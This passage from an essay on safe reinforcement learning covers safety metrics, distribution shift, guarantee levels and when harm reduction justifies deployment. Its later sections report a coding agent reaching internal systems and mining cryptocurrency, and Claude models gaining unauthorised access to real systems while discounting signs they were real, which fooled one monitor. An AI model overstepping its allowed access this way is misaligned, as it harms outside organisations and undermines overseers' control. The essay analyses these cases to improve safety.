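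Training can also steer the agent towards a safeguard's weak points, as it did in Road Runner, so changes to its policy are not random. Developers can freeze the policy and test it for 3,000 episodes, but the result applies only to the frozen policy, not to further exploration.

### What different measures count

Whether violations fell also depends on how researchers count them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with eight simulated tasks, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. A policy would pass even if three episodes had a cost of 1,000 each and the rest had none. The test covers only the final policy, though the paper reports violations during training separately. *SteinGate* uses the share of episodes that stay within the cost limit, so many low-cost episodes cannot offset a high-cost one. However, this measure treats a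 slight excess the same as a disastrous one, and it leaves out the first 80% of training.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared several measures on the same training runs. It measured severity by the conditional value-at-risk, here the average cost of the worst half of episodes. In a task where a simulated robot had to reach goals, CPO's final policy had an average cost of 42.6, but the worst half of its episodes averaged 85.2, so the other half had no cost.

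They also introduced a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average those values over the worst 10% of batches in each third of training. The measure distinguishes an agent that briefly touches a boundary many times from one that stays beyond it, even if both have the same total cost.

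The table shows their results on a task where the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden area. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit is 5 per episode of 50 steps. SAC is a standard algorithm that reuses old data. SAC-LB adds a penalty that rises steeply near the cost limit, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Algorithm | Cost rate over all of training | Longest unsafe run, last third of training | Final policy's average cost |
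|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with adjusted penalty | 0.21 | 19% of the episode | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 20% | 8.28 |
| SAC with adjusted penalty | 0.19 | 47% | 6.29 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 50% | 0.01 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 56% | 0 |

The last two columns rank the algorithms in opposite orders. CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but WCSAC's longest violations lasted about 25 steps and CPO's about 10. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, although its final policy broke the limit and WCSAC's hardly ever entered the forbidden area. The batches for TRPO and CPO contained ten episodes and the others only one, which should have made TRPO and CPO look worse on the length of their longest violations. All figures are averages of just three training runs.

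TRPO has the shortest unsafe runs because it learned to cross the forbidden area by the most direct route. A low value can therefore come from an agent that has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy, so Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure together with the cost. The measure suits harm that builds up over time, such as overheating, but a fatal collision that lasts one step would count as only 2% of a 50-step episode.

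Recorded costs can also be low because something has gone wrong. In a hopping-robot task, some episodes ended early, leaving the robot fewer steps in which to incur costs. Dividing the unsafe run by the episode's length partly corrects for this.

In TRPO and CPO, the longest unsafe runs mostly occurred early in training, so final averages and late-training measures leave out most of them. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives one reason why early training is dangerous. Its method takes smaller exploratory steps when the predicted cost exceeds the limit, but it cannot control the cost effectively while the predictions are still unreliable.

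### New patients and new tasks

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to the mix of situations in those tests. Suppose a robot always falls on ice, which it meets in one of every 2,000 test episodes but in one of every ten episodes during winter. Its failure rate is 0.05% in the tests and 10% in winter, and it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 test episodes without a fall. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) warns that statistical limits on violations depend on such differences, and that agents in complex environments cannot realistically encounter every state during training.

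In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with diabetes. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The policies could not observe these differences directly.

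The researchers then added a shield that predicts each patient's blood sugar and makes an action less likely if the predicted level is dangerous. It increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% for two of the better algorithms. The shield only reduces harm, because the policy can still choose a risky action. It stops using predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors had caused too many corrections. Hypoglycaemia starts at 70, so the policy acts without this check between 60 and 70, when the patient is already in danger. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. The new patients were also simulated, so the experiment may underestimate the gap between tests and real treatment.

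Safe behaviour may be harder to transfer to new tasks than ordinary skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares networks trained to imitate two kinds of controller, one designed to withstand disturbances and one without this safety requirement. On the training tasks, the networks' errors were 2.6 and 2.3. On new tasks, the error was about 3,900 for the network imitating the safe controller and 50 for the other. The paper's explanation, proved for a class of linear systems, is that the best safe controller changes more sharply from one task to the next. Good results on training tasks could therefore be especially misleading about safety.

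### Harm that no cost recorded

An agent can also do harm that its developers never thought to measure. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the report, the first warning came from a firewall, "not from training curves." The firewall had detected attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

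The team first suspected an ordinary security problem. But the alerts recurred in several runs, during episodes when the agent was running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. In one case, it opened a connection to an outside computer. Its tasks did not include or require any of these actions.

This is fairly good evidence that an agent can do harm during training that its reward and cost do not measure, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. The account doesn't include the number of affected episodes or a comparison with the model's behaviour before this training. It also first places the events in the collection of recorded runs and only later attributes them to reinforcement learning. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* places them only in reinforcement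 learning runs. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests a deliberate escape, while the technical report describes side effects of the agent's use of tools.

The usual measures would not have helped here, since the cost can be zero on every step of a training run while the agent misuses the computers it runs on. Monitoring that doesn't depend on the reward or cost, such as the firewall, can reveal some of the harm those measures leave out.

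### What a higher level of safety promises

The table lists Brunke and colleagues' three levels of safety as conditions on c, which is positive when the robot breaks a safety rule.

| Level | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| III | The robot always obeys the rule | c ≤ 0 at every step |
| II | The robot obeys the rule with a set probability | P(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step |
| I | The method encourages the robot to obey | A penalty for breaking the rule, or a limit on expected total cost |

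A system can combine levels. For example, a robot may have an absolute limit on motor force but only a penalty for leaving its lane.

Level II is weaker than it may sound, because p applies to each step. If p is 99.9% and violations are independent, a drone that receives a hundred commands per second has only a 37% chance of flying for ten seconds without a violation. Limiting the chance of a violation over a whole episode would require a much higher p.

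Level III requires a proof, so test results cannot establish it. At best, 3,000 clean episodes support a claim like Level II for one fixed policy in the test conditions. The Level III proofs that Brunke and colleagues review cover disturbances only up to a limit that engineers must know in advance. If the real disturbances exceed that limit, a method with a Level III proof may protect a robot less than a Level I method that has worked for years in the same conditions.

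A failed assumption can also remove the guarantee from every episode at once. In the proof for SOOPER, 1 − δ is the probability of a single event, that the learned model is calibrated as Wendl and colleagues define it. If δ is 5%, there may therefore be a 5% chance that the proof guarantees nothing about any episode, which is different from allowing one episode in 20 to exceed the limit on expected cost. Someone with only one robot cannot average out this risk. SafeOpt's failures with a guessed β were similarly concentrated in some functions.

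### An assumed boundary that failed

An agent can do harm outside its test environment, although developers often assume it can't. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations. Although the models were not in training, and so were not exploring in order to learn, the cases are relevant here because the developers relied on the same kind of boundary that makes exploration in a simulator harmless.

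The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of those tests had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

The number of known failures also depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It missed a fourth because the scan had left out a group of transcripts of runs with internet access. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In July Anthropic had described the incidents mainly as operational failures, but after further analysis it found that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems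 were real.

In a simulated version of the most serious case, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. That is a large fall, but a rate of 31% is still not safe. The figures also don't predict how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harm. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. It remains uncertain how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

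### When harm reduction is enough

Insisting on proof can also do harm, because an approximate safeguard may be the only one available. Proofs of safe exploration depend on prior knowledge that developers may not have, and some, such as SPIBB's, require unrealistic amounts of data. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that approximate filters on an agent's actions can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while the agent earns at least as much reward as with standard constrained methods. Those experiments were run in simulation, but they show that reducing harm need not make an agent worse at its task.

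Existing practice also does harm. Suppose a treatment causes dangerously low blood sugar on one day in ten, and a new policy would halve this. Each year of waiting for a proof would mean about 18 more dangerous days for every patient. A reasonable developer should compare the new policy with what would happen without it rather than with perfect safety.

This comparison becomes harder as failures become rarer. If the existing controller fails once in 10,000 episodes, the new policy needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure to establish, at 95% confidence, that it fails no more often. Tests can therefore show a fall in common, minor harm much sooner than a fall in rare disasters.

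Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if a shared weakness defeats all three for 2% of dangerous actions, at least 2% get through, which is 20 times as many. For example, the mistaken belief that an environment was simulated weakened both Mythos 5's own caution and one of Anthropic's monitors. In the most serious incident, that monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Another set of monitors, designed to block escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behaviour.

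A poor safeguard can also make things worse. *SafeExplorer* (2026) found that weak recovery controllers for simulated walking robots led to about three times as many falls as standard PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. The paper recommends checking how many falls a controller can prevent before using it in training. It also states that fewer falls in simulation do not guarantee safety in the real world.

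A fall in harm during tests is a good reason to deploy a policy if the policy does less harm than existing practice and people can notice and repair its failures. The data-centre trial nearly met these conditions, since an overheated aisle can cool down again and the operator at first handed over only some of the cooling units. An agent that continues to learn needs closer supervision because each update makes its earlier record less relevant.

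If a single failure is irreversible, the total number of trials matters as much as the failure rate. Reducing a helicopter's crash rate from 1% to 0.1% per flight increases its expected life from 100 flights to 1,000, but even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one crash in 5,000 flights is over 99%. The reduction is a clear improvement for a company with many cheap drones, but it is not enough if a crash could kill people on the ground and the flights are unnecessary.

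Keeping the total risk of a crash over 5,000 flights below 1% would require a crash rate of at most about two per million flights, and showing this by testing alone would take about 1.5 million flights without a crash. The agent should therefore explore only if safety is assured in another way, such as by a well-supported proof or by keeping the helicopter where a crash cannot hurt anyone.

The argument can still hold when harm is irreversible. If the existing treatment kills some patients, a policy that kills fewer can be worth using. But the comparison has to include the chance that one flaw in a shared policy harms many patients at once, which a single doctor's mistake rarely does.
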